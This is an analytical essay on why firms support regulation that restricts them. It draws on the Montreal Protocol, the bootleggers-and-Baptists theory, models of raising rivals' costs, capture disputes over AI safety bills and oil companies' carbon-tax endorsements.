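However, it is easy to call a policy symbolic too early. When Elizabeth Warren was setting up a federal agency to protect borrowers, Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010) accused her of providing symbolic reassurance. The agency later made financial companies return billions of dollars to their customers.

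### Starting small

Chayes and Chayes wrote before Downs and colleagues criticized their school, but their article contains a reply. They begin by arguing that it isn't suspicious for governments to sign treaties they are willing to follow. In their view, a treaty should fit its members' interests, and years of negotiation within and between governments help members work out what those interests are. If many members break a treaty, the bargain probably never suited them, and heavier penalties won't fix that.

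Second, they argue that many failures to comply have nothing to do with cheating. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met its requirement to report their use of the chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the staff and expertise to do so, which a fine would not have provided.

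The most important point for judging political agreements is that weak commitments can be strengthened over time. A treaty meant to include nearly every country may need to start with what the least capable can manage, which Chayes and Chayes call a "low obligational ante", and require more as members gain experience. They cite a 1979 convention on air pollution in Europe that began as a general promise to cooperate and added limits on sulfur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. A critic who measured its depth in 1979 would have found almost none. By the same reasoning, a law that requires little when rivals pass it may be the first step toward one that requires a lot.

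But later agreements do not necessarily require more than earlier ones. Chayes and Chayes cite the treaties on Mediterranean pollution as an example of their pattern, with a general convention in 1976 followed by protocols in 1980 and 1982. Downs and colleagues call the same effort an embarrassing failure. In their account, governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and provided no way to enforce what was left, and pollution then increased.

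Downs and his colleagues later tried to compare the two approaches directly, using the 50 environmental agreements. Fourteen had started as advocates of gradual deepening recommend, with broad membership, soft obligations, near-unanimous voting and no coercion. Seven others had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and had let more countries in later. The typical agreement in the first group had changed behavior significantly less, even after the researchers allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of that group seemed to have achieved nothing. Membership in the seven strict agreements had grown by an average of 308 percent.

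Seven is a small sample, and Downs's own objection applies to the result. The governments that founded the strict agreements presumably did so because they already meant to act, and they might have cut pollution under softer terms too. Still, the comparison undermines the hope that weak agreements reliably grow stronger by themselves. In a later review, the political scientist Beth Simmons describes how researchers have moved from debating which school was right to testing specific mechanisms, with much better data.

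### From Vienna to a ban

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of a weak agreement that became a strong one, and a company it regulated helped bring it about. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's response. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and in the meantime it argued against regulation.

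DuPont lost the argument over aerosols. Consumer brands began dropping CFCs in 1975, and federal agencies then moved to end the nonessential uses. This left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices rose no faster than inflation for more than a decade. In 1980, DuPont helped organize a trade alliance against further rules. Soon afterwards, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which were too expensive to compete.

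The first treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, required very little. It committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information, and only "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". That year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that was larger and had opened faster than anyone had predicted.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modeling the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. One of the two scientists and the director of the trade alliance concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry moved first. That September, DuPont publicly supported an international protocol to limit emissions. The company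 still denied any immediate hazard at current levels. It also said that substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if companies had an incentive to make them, which neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

Representatives of 46 nations adopted the protocol in Montreal in September 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* gives the schedule as a freeze at 1986 levels from July 1990, a 20 percent cut by mid-1994 and a further 30 percent by mid-1999. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the agency and environmental groups wanted a complete phase-out within ten. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company preferred the diluted international deal to the stricter domestic rules that might have come instead. At this point its endorsement was much like the invented firm's.

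Downs and colleagues consider the 1987 protocol shallow. They cite economists who concluded that it formalized cuts that producers were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before governments ratified it. But companies that expect a rule start to adjust early, so the treaty may have caused those early cuts. The choice of baseline matters too. DuPont's scientists expected CFC use to keep growing by several percent a year. At 3 percent a year, production in 1999 would have been almost 50 percent higher than in 1986, and the protocol's limit would have been about two-thirds below that level.

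The treaty soon changed. According to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. An international panel of scientists then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and three weeks after the refusal the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. DuPont said it had changed its position only because of the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company's 1986 decision had already set the direction and the new findings sped things up.

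The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency called for a complete phase-out of CFCs in September 1988. The members of the protocol agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFCs by 2000, and added other chemicals to the list. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that DuPont had moved its CFC deadline up to 1996. In Copenhagen in 1992, governments also adopted 1996 as the deadline for industrialized countries. In 2016 they extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many uses and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

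### What let it deepen

The early, undemanding stage helped by giving governments a forum before the alarming evidence arrived. The protocol also let them tighten the limits on listed chemicals by vote, without every country having to ratify a new treaty. But members of the Mediterranean agreements had a forum too, so the forum cannot be the whole explanation.

One difference was that scientists could measure the damage, which turned out to be worse than expected. Another was the cost of the alternatives. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, so no producer could expect customers to switch until governments required everyone to. Yet the chemical made up so little of a refrigerator's price that manufacturers could absorb the increase. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had a head start because it had patented a way to make the leading substitute in 1980.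 Downs thinks changes in relative prices like this one explain more of the growth in cooperation than discussion among governments does.

Incentives also played a part. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In London the richer members also set up a fund to help developing countries. Those countries' use of CFCs was growing fast, and their refusal to join would have put the whole treaty at risk. The fund is the kind of help the managerial school recommends, but it also fits Downs's view, because he counts the threat to withhold a promised benefit as a form of enforcement.

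DuPont's support for stricter rules had a limit. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone, the company told Congress that no other technology was ready for every use. It also warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress restricted HCFCs in 1990 anyway and required an eventual ban on the most widely used one. By 1991, DuPont had accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs.

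## The view that each party expects to gain

On this view, rivals agree because each expects to gain, while someone outside the agreement loses. A firm can support a policy that restricts it and costs it money because the policy costs its competitors more or prevents something worse. DuPont, for example, backed limits on its own product partly to avoid stricter ones.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

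The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal government's Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review rules that agencies had proposed. He had collected examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that many of them already knew plenty. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries sometimes worried he would get rid of a costly rule. He came to think that companies and unions want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while seeming to serve only the public.

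His example is the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because the laws gave them a day without legal competition. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

In a sequel, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle explains what each partner contributes. The Baptists supply an argument that politicians can repeat in public, and they monitor enforcement so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers supply money and political help. Yandle thinks lasting regulation of this kind needs both. But the partners agree only up to a point. A ban on drinking on Sundays might have pleased the Baptists, but it would have ruined the bootleggers' sales on their best day. Bootleggers therefore care more about a law's terms than its principle,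 so an observer should look for private gain in the terms.

Yandle's favorite case from the 1970s is a rule about coal. A power plant can reduce its sulfur emissions by installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas, or by burning low-sulfur coal, much of which comes from the American West. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required scrubbers on every new coal plant, even one that burned low-sulfur coal. A plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had much less reason to pay extra for western coal. Groups tied to the high-sulfur mines of the East celebrated the rule, and so did most environmental groups. Western miners and electricity customers paid for it. A limit on emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to comply, so the private gain came from the choice to require scrubbers instead.

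The timber company Weyerhaeuser made money from a rule that restricted its own logging. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices soared, and its earnings in the first quarter of 1992 were 81 percent higher than a year before. These profits don't show that Weyerhaeuser worked for the rule, though according to the Wall Street Journal report that Yandle cites, the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own.

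### Costs that hurt a rival more

The simplest way for a firm to gain from a rule is for the rule to raise its rivals' costs by more than its own. Suppose that compliance costs every firm $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, and 25 percent for one with $20 million. If the large firm makes 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales, it needs only $25 million a year in new sales to recover the cost, which is little more than the small firm's revenue.

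Costs that rise with output can have the same effect. In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, the political scientist Amanda Kennard (2020) models two firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to make. A rule raises both firms' cost per unit, but by different amounts. She finds that a firm profits from a stricter rule only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rival's unit cost as to its own.

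In an invented example, two competing firms have no production costs except those a rule adds, and the market price is $100 minus the number of units on sale. Without a rule, each firm earns about $1,111. If a rule adds $5 a unit to one firm's costs and $20 to the other's, the first firm's profit rises to about $1,344 and the second's falls to about $469. Customers pay more, because the price rises from about $33 to $42. If the rule adds $5 and $8 instead, both firms' profits fall, and neither has a selfish reason to support it.

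A firm is less likely to support a rule that doesn't cover some of its competitors. If the rule doesn't cover two foreign firms that sell in the same market, a domestic firm needs a fourfold cost advantage over its domestic rival to gain from the rule.

Kennard tested the idea on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and stalled in the Senate. The bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The aluminum producer Alcoa was one of the bill's loudest supporters and belonged to an industry group whose draft became the model for it. Long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covered nearly 70 percent of Alcoa's smelting. Alcoa's competitor Noranda, whose only smelter ran almost entirely on coal-fired electricity, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

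Her sample included 8,216 publicly traded American firms, although missing data reduced her two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 firms. She counted a firm as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and endorsed it in public. She estimated how much the bill would cost a firm's competitors from the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power or had coal reserves. When that share was one standard deviation above average, a firm was about 70 percent more likely than usual to lobby for the bill. Whether the firm itself was in a high-cost area made no significant difference.

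These are correlations, and a firm's location is a crude guide to its costs. Still, Kennard measured who stood to gain separately from who supported the bill, which makes her evidence stronger than an explanation devised after seeing the coalition. Her findings also complicate Yandle's 1999 joke that firms don't lobby for more taxes and only economists do, when someone else will pay. The bill put a price on emissions, much as a tax would, and firms that expected to pay that price lobbied for the bill.

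Polluting firms that backed international climate agreements may not have expected to pay the full cost. *Market responses to global governance* argues that such firms can profit from these agreements when their governments shield them from the cost. Major European firms, for example, received free permits in the early years of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2008.

### Paying to avoid something worse

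A firm can also gain from a rule that gives it no advantage over anyone, if the rule makes a worse one less likely. Suppose a company thinks there is some chance that the government will take 50 percent of its equity. It can offer 5 percent now in the hope of satisfying the public. Each percentage point the offer takes off the chance of the larger loss saves the company, on average, half a percent of its equity. So the offer is worth making if it cuts that chance by more than ten percentage points, or slightly less if the 5 percent would count toward the 50.

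If a company sees a 20 percent chance of losing half its equity, its expected loss is 10 percent of its equity. If giving up a 5 percent stake cuts that chance to 8 percent, the total expected loss, including the stake, falls to 9 percent. If the chance falls only to 12 percent, the total rises to 11 percent. A company that puts the chance below 10 percent cannot gain from the offer, because its expected loss is already less than 5 percent. OpenAI's reported talks about a 5 percent stake would fit this arithmetic, though a company that believed in public ownership could make the same offer. An offer can also backfire, because conceding the principle may make the larger demand harder to resist.

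In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, the political scientist Jonas Meckling (2015) treats hedging as a distinct corporate strategy. He sorts firms by whether a policy would help or hurt them and by how much regulatory pressure they feel. A firm that would lose from a rule can oppose it while the rule looks unlikely. Once some rule looks inevitable, the firm does better to hedge by helping write a version it can accept. His model is a typology, not a statistical test, but it explains how a company can move from opposing regulation to supporting it while still not wanting it.

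Companies can also change sides because they learn that a rule suits them. Colorado's largest electric utility, Xcel Energy, opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. According to Kennard, it discovered that the requirement was much harder on competitors with older gas plants, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, propose a theory of such shifts over several rounds of policymaking. If they are right, a company's position on an early version of a rule is a poor guide to its position on later versions.

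Parties can also hedge by choosing a predictable rule over an unpredictable government. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised controls worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. Others hedge by being the first to propose a rule. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that governments should be able to block dangerous AI systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* calls the timing deliberate. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, while Congress was negotiating a deal to override state AI laws.

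### The capture charge

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The economist George Stigler, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), thought that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. According to Yandle, Stigler's theory helps predict which groups will win contests over regulation, and Yandle's own theory adds that they need a moral argument to win.

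The best-known charge of regulatory capture in AI politics came from David Sacks. In October 2025, when he was still Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He claimed that the company's warnings encouraged state laws that damaged startups.

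Anthropic's chief executive replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law his company had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption and startups were among its most important customers.

This kind of exemption removes the advantage in the $5 million example, because the $20 million firm pays nothing, and it could even put large companies at a slight disadvantage. Amodei told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". A company that had only learned to avoid the accusation would say the same, but the exemption has the same effect on startups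 whatever the motive.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere, but thinks the companies have a strong motive to support costly rules, which could hold off challengers. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Legislators also depend on the leading companies' expertise when they decide whom to regulate. R Street would prefer private bodies, such as insurers and standards associations, to compete in setting rules.

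This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but R Street doesn't identify an AI law that has entrenched the leading companies. R Street's remedy faces a similar objection, because large companies can also shape private standards.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, accepts part of the charge but rejects its conclusion. Sacks had said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices that license American drivers. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) replies that large restaurant chains probably do comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

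The restaurant comparison is weak on competition, because training a leading AI model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and we can't tell from the number of restaurants how many there would be without the rules. But Kahn is right that an advantage for large firms is one drawback of a rule, which people can weigh against its benefits. In the exchange that Kahn describes, Amodei adds that AI concentrates economic power anyway because of the computing power it needs.

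Sacks also argues that an approval agency would handicap American companies against Chinese ones that are not subject to it. This is in tension with his charge of capture, because in Kennard's model, competitors that a rule doesn't cover make it harder for any domestic firm to gain from it. Anthropic could still gain if its customers were unwilling to switch to Chinese models, but the stronger the Chinese competition is, the weaker the motive for capture.

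In September 2026 the argument turned to a joint slowdown. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The worry is reasonable, since companies that agree to make less of something can often charge more for it, just as owners of private timberland charged more when the federal forests closed. But a company that sincerely feared the technology would also have reason to want an exemption, because slowing down alone would mean losing customers to a competitor that didn't. The request is therefore weak evidence of motive.

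Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval process, to discipline the companies. Yandle similarly preferred liability in 1999, arguing that an industry cannot build a cartel around lawsuits because judges are too unpredictable. Whether one agrees depends on the kind of harm one expects. Liability normally makes a company pay after the damage. That works if the damage is limited and the company can afford it, but it is a poor remedy for an irreversible catastrophe.

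### Capture in the other direction

Other critics think AI companies are more likely to capture policy by keeping it weak. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with distorted priorities. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use their own privacy and safety techniques to influence the law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of a race with foreign adversaries makes leniency look like the only patriotic choice.

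The same company can lobby both for and against regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle called this a potential bootlegger's move because OpenAI could help set the standards for everyone else, though he allowed that Altman might be sincere. According to *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an opinion piece on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI also lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which carries strict legal duties. Both positions could serve the company's interests, so the theory easily explains either one.

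In October 2026, critics saw self-interest in a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic wrote, but for opposite reasons. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the draft leaked to the press and put the company on the defensive. Sacks thought the bill reached too far. It treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier system, and he warned that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper.

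Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries about AI catastrophes, thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he objects that it would override some state laws without setting a very strong federal standard. It would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, but he thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue the case in court later. He suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first. Mowshowitz was responding to Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and had publicly defended the draft. Cimino had said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the government could abuse such a large power, and that the company would revise the section on state laws to make the states' continuing role clearer.

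Both critics could be right, since a bill can burden small companies while being lenient with large ones, which is the pattern Yandle described. Judging either charge doesn't require knowing what Anthropic wanted. Sacks's depends on how many startups the bill would cover and what compliance would cost them, and Mowshowitz's depends on how often a court would refuse or delay an urgent request.

### Motive and merit

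A selfish motive doesn't make a policy bad. The scrubber rule was wasteful because it ignored how clean the coal was, and it would have been just as wasteful if the eastern mines had opposed it. Whether protecting the owl's habitat was a good idea doesn't depend on what it did for Weyerhaeuser's profits.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. About a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump administration officials were considering government review of new models before release, because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Evidence about the danger persuaded them, and it would have been just as relevant if Anthropic had been hoping to profit from the rules.

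The theory also fits nearly every coalition. Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and he described the European Union as a bootlegger for wanting climate rules that would cost the United States more. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another former regulator, calls such coalitions universal and finds that they also resist deregulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may want AI rules that protect their work.

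If 95% of sound policies and 95% of unsound ones are profitable for someone, finding out who profits from a policy doesn't change the odds that it is sound. Only a more specific finding is informative, for example that a clause raises competitors' costs without serving the rule's stated purpose.

The theory also does not reliably explain why one coalition formed and not another. SB 53 applied to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both could easily afford to comply. But Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, as The Decoder reported, and OpenAI reportedly put legal pressure on some of the bill's supporters. A theory about large and small companies does not explain this difference, though the companies' beliefs or existing practices may.

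Research on climate policy has added other influences to the theory. *Breaking Ranks* argues that pressure from fellow members of a business coalition can lead a firm to oppose environmental rules. In *Fighting the Future*, Finnegan and Meckling (2026) find that American firms with more short-term investors oppose climate policy more. They attribute this to pressure to avoid immediate costs, even those that would bring later gains. These influences make the theory more realistic, but they also make it easier to fit the theory to any outcome after the fact.

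The theory is easier to test if one asks when it predicts that support will end. Yandle's 1983 article suggests that coalitions weaken when their members stand to gain less. AT&T, for instance, had less reason to defend its telephone monopoly once microwave and satellite technology created profitable businesses that the old rules barred it from entering. Similarly, a company that backs a safety law to burden its smaller rivals should lose interest if legislators exempt those rivals.

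SB 53 is a partial test of this view. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. Anthropic supported the exemption for smaller developers, which is evidence against the charge that it wanted to hurt startups. But legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which made the law cheaper for Anthropic to comply with.

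## Do firms still back a policy once a price is attached? Carbon dividends

With carbon dividends, we can check whether companies still support a policy when an actual price is put to a vote, or when they lose what they were promised in return. Several oil companies endorsed a specific price in 2017. American voters and legislators have since considered versions of the idea, and Canada and Switzerland have enacted versions of it.

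### The arithmetic of a dividend

Under a carbon dividend policy, the government charges a fixed amount for each ton of carbon dioxide that a fuel will release. It usually collects the money from the companies that produce, import or distribute the fuel, and they raise their prices to cover it. Heating, driving and anything made with fossil fuels become more expensive. The government then divides the revenue equally among residents.

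Suppose the tax is $40 a ton and the average resident is responsible for 12.5 tons a year, counting the fuel that companies burn to make what she buys. She pays $500 in higher prices and gets $500 back. A household of four that is responsible for 40 tons, 10 below the average for its size, pays $1,600, receives $2,000 and gains $400, while one responsible for 60 tons pays $2,400 and loses $400.

The household that gains still has a reason to use less fuel. If it cuts its emissions by another five tons, it saves $200, and its dividend hardly changes, because the payment depends on the whole country's total.

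More than half of households should gain, because rich people travel and buy more, which raises the payment above what most households lose to higher prices. The Climate Leadership Council's *Founding Statement* (2017) estimated that 70 percent of Americans would be better off. Estimates like this compare the payment with higher prices, but they can leave out any wages or investment income lost because of the tax. Canadians later argued bitterly over that omission.

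### The offer to each side

In February 2017, a group of prominent Republicans proposed a tax of this kind. The group included the former Treasury secretary Henry Paulson and the former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz. People called it the Baker-Shultz plan. The tax would start at $40 a ton and rise every year. Scientific American's *Republicans Offer to Tax Carbon Emissions* put the revenue at about $194 billion. Gasoline would cost about 36 cents more a gallon, according to the news agency AFP in *Oil giants endorse carbon tax after Trump's Paris exit* (2017).

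The Climate Leadership Council, which published the plan, announced its founding members in a full-page newspaper advertisement that June. They included ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total, and ConocoPhillips also joined. The plan had four parts: the tax, the dividend, the repeal of carbon regulations that the tax made unnecessary, and a charge on imports based on their makers' carbon emissions.

The plan offered each side something. By the Council's estimate, environmentalists would get larger emission cuts than all current and earlier climate regulations had achieved. Conservatives would get rid of rules they disliked without giving the government more money to spend. Manufacturers would get the import charge, which would stop foreign competitors from undercutting them. Oil companies would face one predictable cost instead of many rules, and the early version also shielded them from lawsuits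 over damage from their emissions.

ConocoPhillips' *Carbon pricing* still describes the exchange openly, saying that a carbon tax should bring "some relief via the elimination of other laws and regulations" on greenhouse gases. Environmentalists liked that part of the plan least. *The Conservative Case for a Carbon Tax* (Stone, 2017) praised the group for taking climate change seriously but called the limits on the Environmental Protection Agency a non-starter for many leading environmentalists. It also gave the plan "a snowball's chance in a forest fire" with the White House or the Republican Congress.

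The Council dropped the legal shield in September 2019. By then, according to Climate XChange's *The Climate Leadership Council Proposal* (2019), it was proposing a tax that would rise 5 percent a year, from $40 to about $65 after ten years. If emissions did not fall on schedule, an automatic mechanism would force larger cuts. The oil companies stayed, and in the Climate Leadership Council's *Council Announces Leading Companies, Christiana Figueres & Ernest Moniz as New Founding Members*, a February 2020 release, the chief executives of BP and Total praised the group's work. So their support did not depend on the shield, though they risked very little by backing a plan that no legislator had yet introduced.

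Economists also endorsed carbon dividends. In January 2019 the Climate Leadership Council published a statement in the Wall Street Journal whose signatories included four former chairs of the Federal Reserve, 15 former chairs of the president's Council of Economic Advisers and 27 Nobel laureates (28 according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*). More than 3,500 American economists eventually signed. *Taxing Away the Problem* (Harnish 2019) summarizes the statement as a call for a carbon tax that would rise each year, replace "cumbersome regulations" and return its revenue to citizens.

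Republican and Democratic appointees both signed the statement, which is some evidence that its economics does not depend on party. This is weaker evidence than thousands of independent judgments would be, because the signatories had largely learned the same theory. The statement also named no starting price and went beyond economics in places. Kaufman (2019), in *Leading Economists Offer 5 Carbon Tax Recommendations*, counted only three and a half of its five points as basic principles of economics. The fifth point recommended equal rebates partly to maximize the "political viability" of a rising tax, but economists have no special authority in predicting how voters will react.

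### ExxonMobil's pledge and its lobbying

On paper, the plan was specific and substantial, with a price, a schedule and a mechanism in case it fell short. It is harder to establish how much the companies wanted it.

ExxonMobil promised $500,000 a year for two years to Americans for Carbon Dividends, a lobbying campaign tied to the Council and led by two former senators (Laursen, 2018, *ExxonMobil Is Giving $1 Million to Conservative Carbon Tax Campaigners*). The company took in $1 million about every two minutes and had spent $11.4 million on lobbying in 2017, according to a Bloomberg story carried by EnergyNow (2018). The yearly pledge was about 4 percent of that lobbying spending.

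This comparison somewhat favors the critics. The $11.4 million covered all of the company's lobbying, and few firms would spend most of their budget on one distant proposal. The pledge was large compared with the $510,000 that ExxonMobil gave in 2017 to state-level candidates, state committees and the national groups for governors and attorneys general. Relative to revenue, however, it was small compared with the contribution from the solar manufacturer First Solar, which gave the same campaign $100,000 a year, a fifth as much as ExxonMobil, with roughly an eightieth of the revenue.

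The timing of the company's support is more informative than the amount. *Inside Exxon's playbook*, an investigation by Greenpeace's journalism unit Unearthed, traces that support to January 2009, when chief executive Rex Tillerson endorsed a carbon tax as an alternative to the stricter cap on emissions that the incoming Obama administration wanted. This looks like hedging against a worse rule. In 2013, after the cap had failed in Congress, Tillerson said he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today". Yet in 2018 a company spokesman said ExxonMobil had supported a revenue-neutral carbon price for a decade.

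In May 2021, a reporter from Unearthed posed as a recruiter and interviewed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, over Zoom. Channel 4 News in Britain broadcast the recording on 30 June. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, and that "the cynical side of me says, yeah, we kind of know that". He said supporting a carbon tax gave the company something to say when people asked what it was in favor of. He called this an effective advocacy tool and said a carbon tax was not going to happen.

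Darren Woods, the chief executive, apologized for the remarks. In *Our position on climate policy and carbon pricing* he called them "disturbing and inaccurate" and wrote that a price on carbon was essential to reaching net zero emissions. The company added that McCoy had not helped develop its policy positions. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace for the full, unedited video so the public could judge the remarks in context.

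There are reasons to discount what McCoy said. He thought he was talking to a recruiter and may have wanted to sound worldly, and he could have predicted that a carbon tax would fail while still wanting it to pass. But he was well placed to know what the company lobbied senators for. He said he spoke every week to the office of Joe Manchin, a pivotal Democratic senator, and that the aim was to strip climate measures and corporate tax increases out of President Biden's infrastructure plan. ExxonMobil replied that its lobbying on the plan concerned taxes that would put American businesses at a disadvantage. Neither McCoy nor ExxonMobil described the company using its access to get a carbon tax passed.

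The expected cost to a company of endorsing a tax depends on how much the endorsement raises the tax's chance of passing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tax would cost a company $1 billion a year and that its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The endorsement then costs the company $5 million a year on average. If it raised the chance from 40 percent to 50 percent, it would cost $100 million a year on average. A company can therefore endorse a tax that has almost no chance of passing at little expected cost, and its endorsement is much better evidence of real support when a bill is close to passing.

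The Council suspended ExxonMobil in August 2021. *Exxon Suspended from Climate Advocacy Group It Helped Form*, a Reuters story in Offshore Engineer, described the suspension as a U-turn. The World Resources Institute, an environmental group that had joined the Council because it wanted a carbon price, welcomed the suspension. ExxonMobil called it "disappointing and counterproductive" and said it would keep promoting carbon pricing (Argus Media, *ExxonMobil suspended from climate group*). It was still doing so that December, according to S&P Global (2021).

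ExxonMobil once backed a carbon tax as a replacement for regulation, but it now recommends a regulation instead. Governments would limit the carbon emitted in making products such as steel, cement and aviation fuel, and tighten the limits over time. The cost would appear in the price of the product "rather than as an explicit tax". Producers who beat the limit could sell credits to those who missed it, so the rule would work somewhat like a carbon price. But it would raise no revenue for the government to return, so there would be no dividend.

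### BP and the voters of Washington state

In November 2018, Washington State's voters rejected Initiative 1631, a carbon fee of $15 a ton that would have risen by $2 a year. BP was backing the Council's proposal of $40 a ton, but it spent $13 million against the initiative, according to The Intercept's *BP Claims to Support Taxing Carbon, but It’s Spending $13 Million* (2018). The oil industry, including BP, spent more than $28 million in total.

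A BP refinery manager gave the company's reasons in a letter to a state legislator. The fee would exempt some of the state's largest polluters, make a successful carbon pricing program harder to create, and leave other state and local carbon rules in place. According to The Intercept, only the last reason revealed the real difference between the two plans. The letter could also have mentioned that the state would have spent the revenue on clean energy, forests and communities, whereas the Council wanted to return all of it.

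Self-interest is enough to explain the spending. The fee would have cost the four refining companies about $70 million a year, according to an analysis described in *4 oil refiners spend big to stop Initiative 1631* (Bernton, 2018). They had put more than $25 million into the campaign, and if the measure failed, they would recover that in a little over four months of avoided fees.

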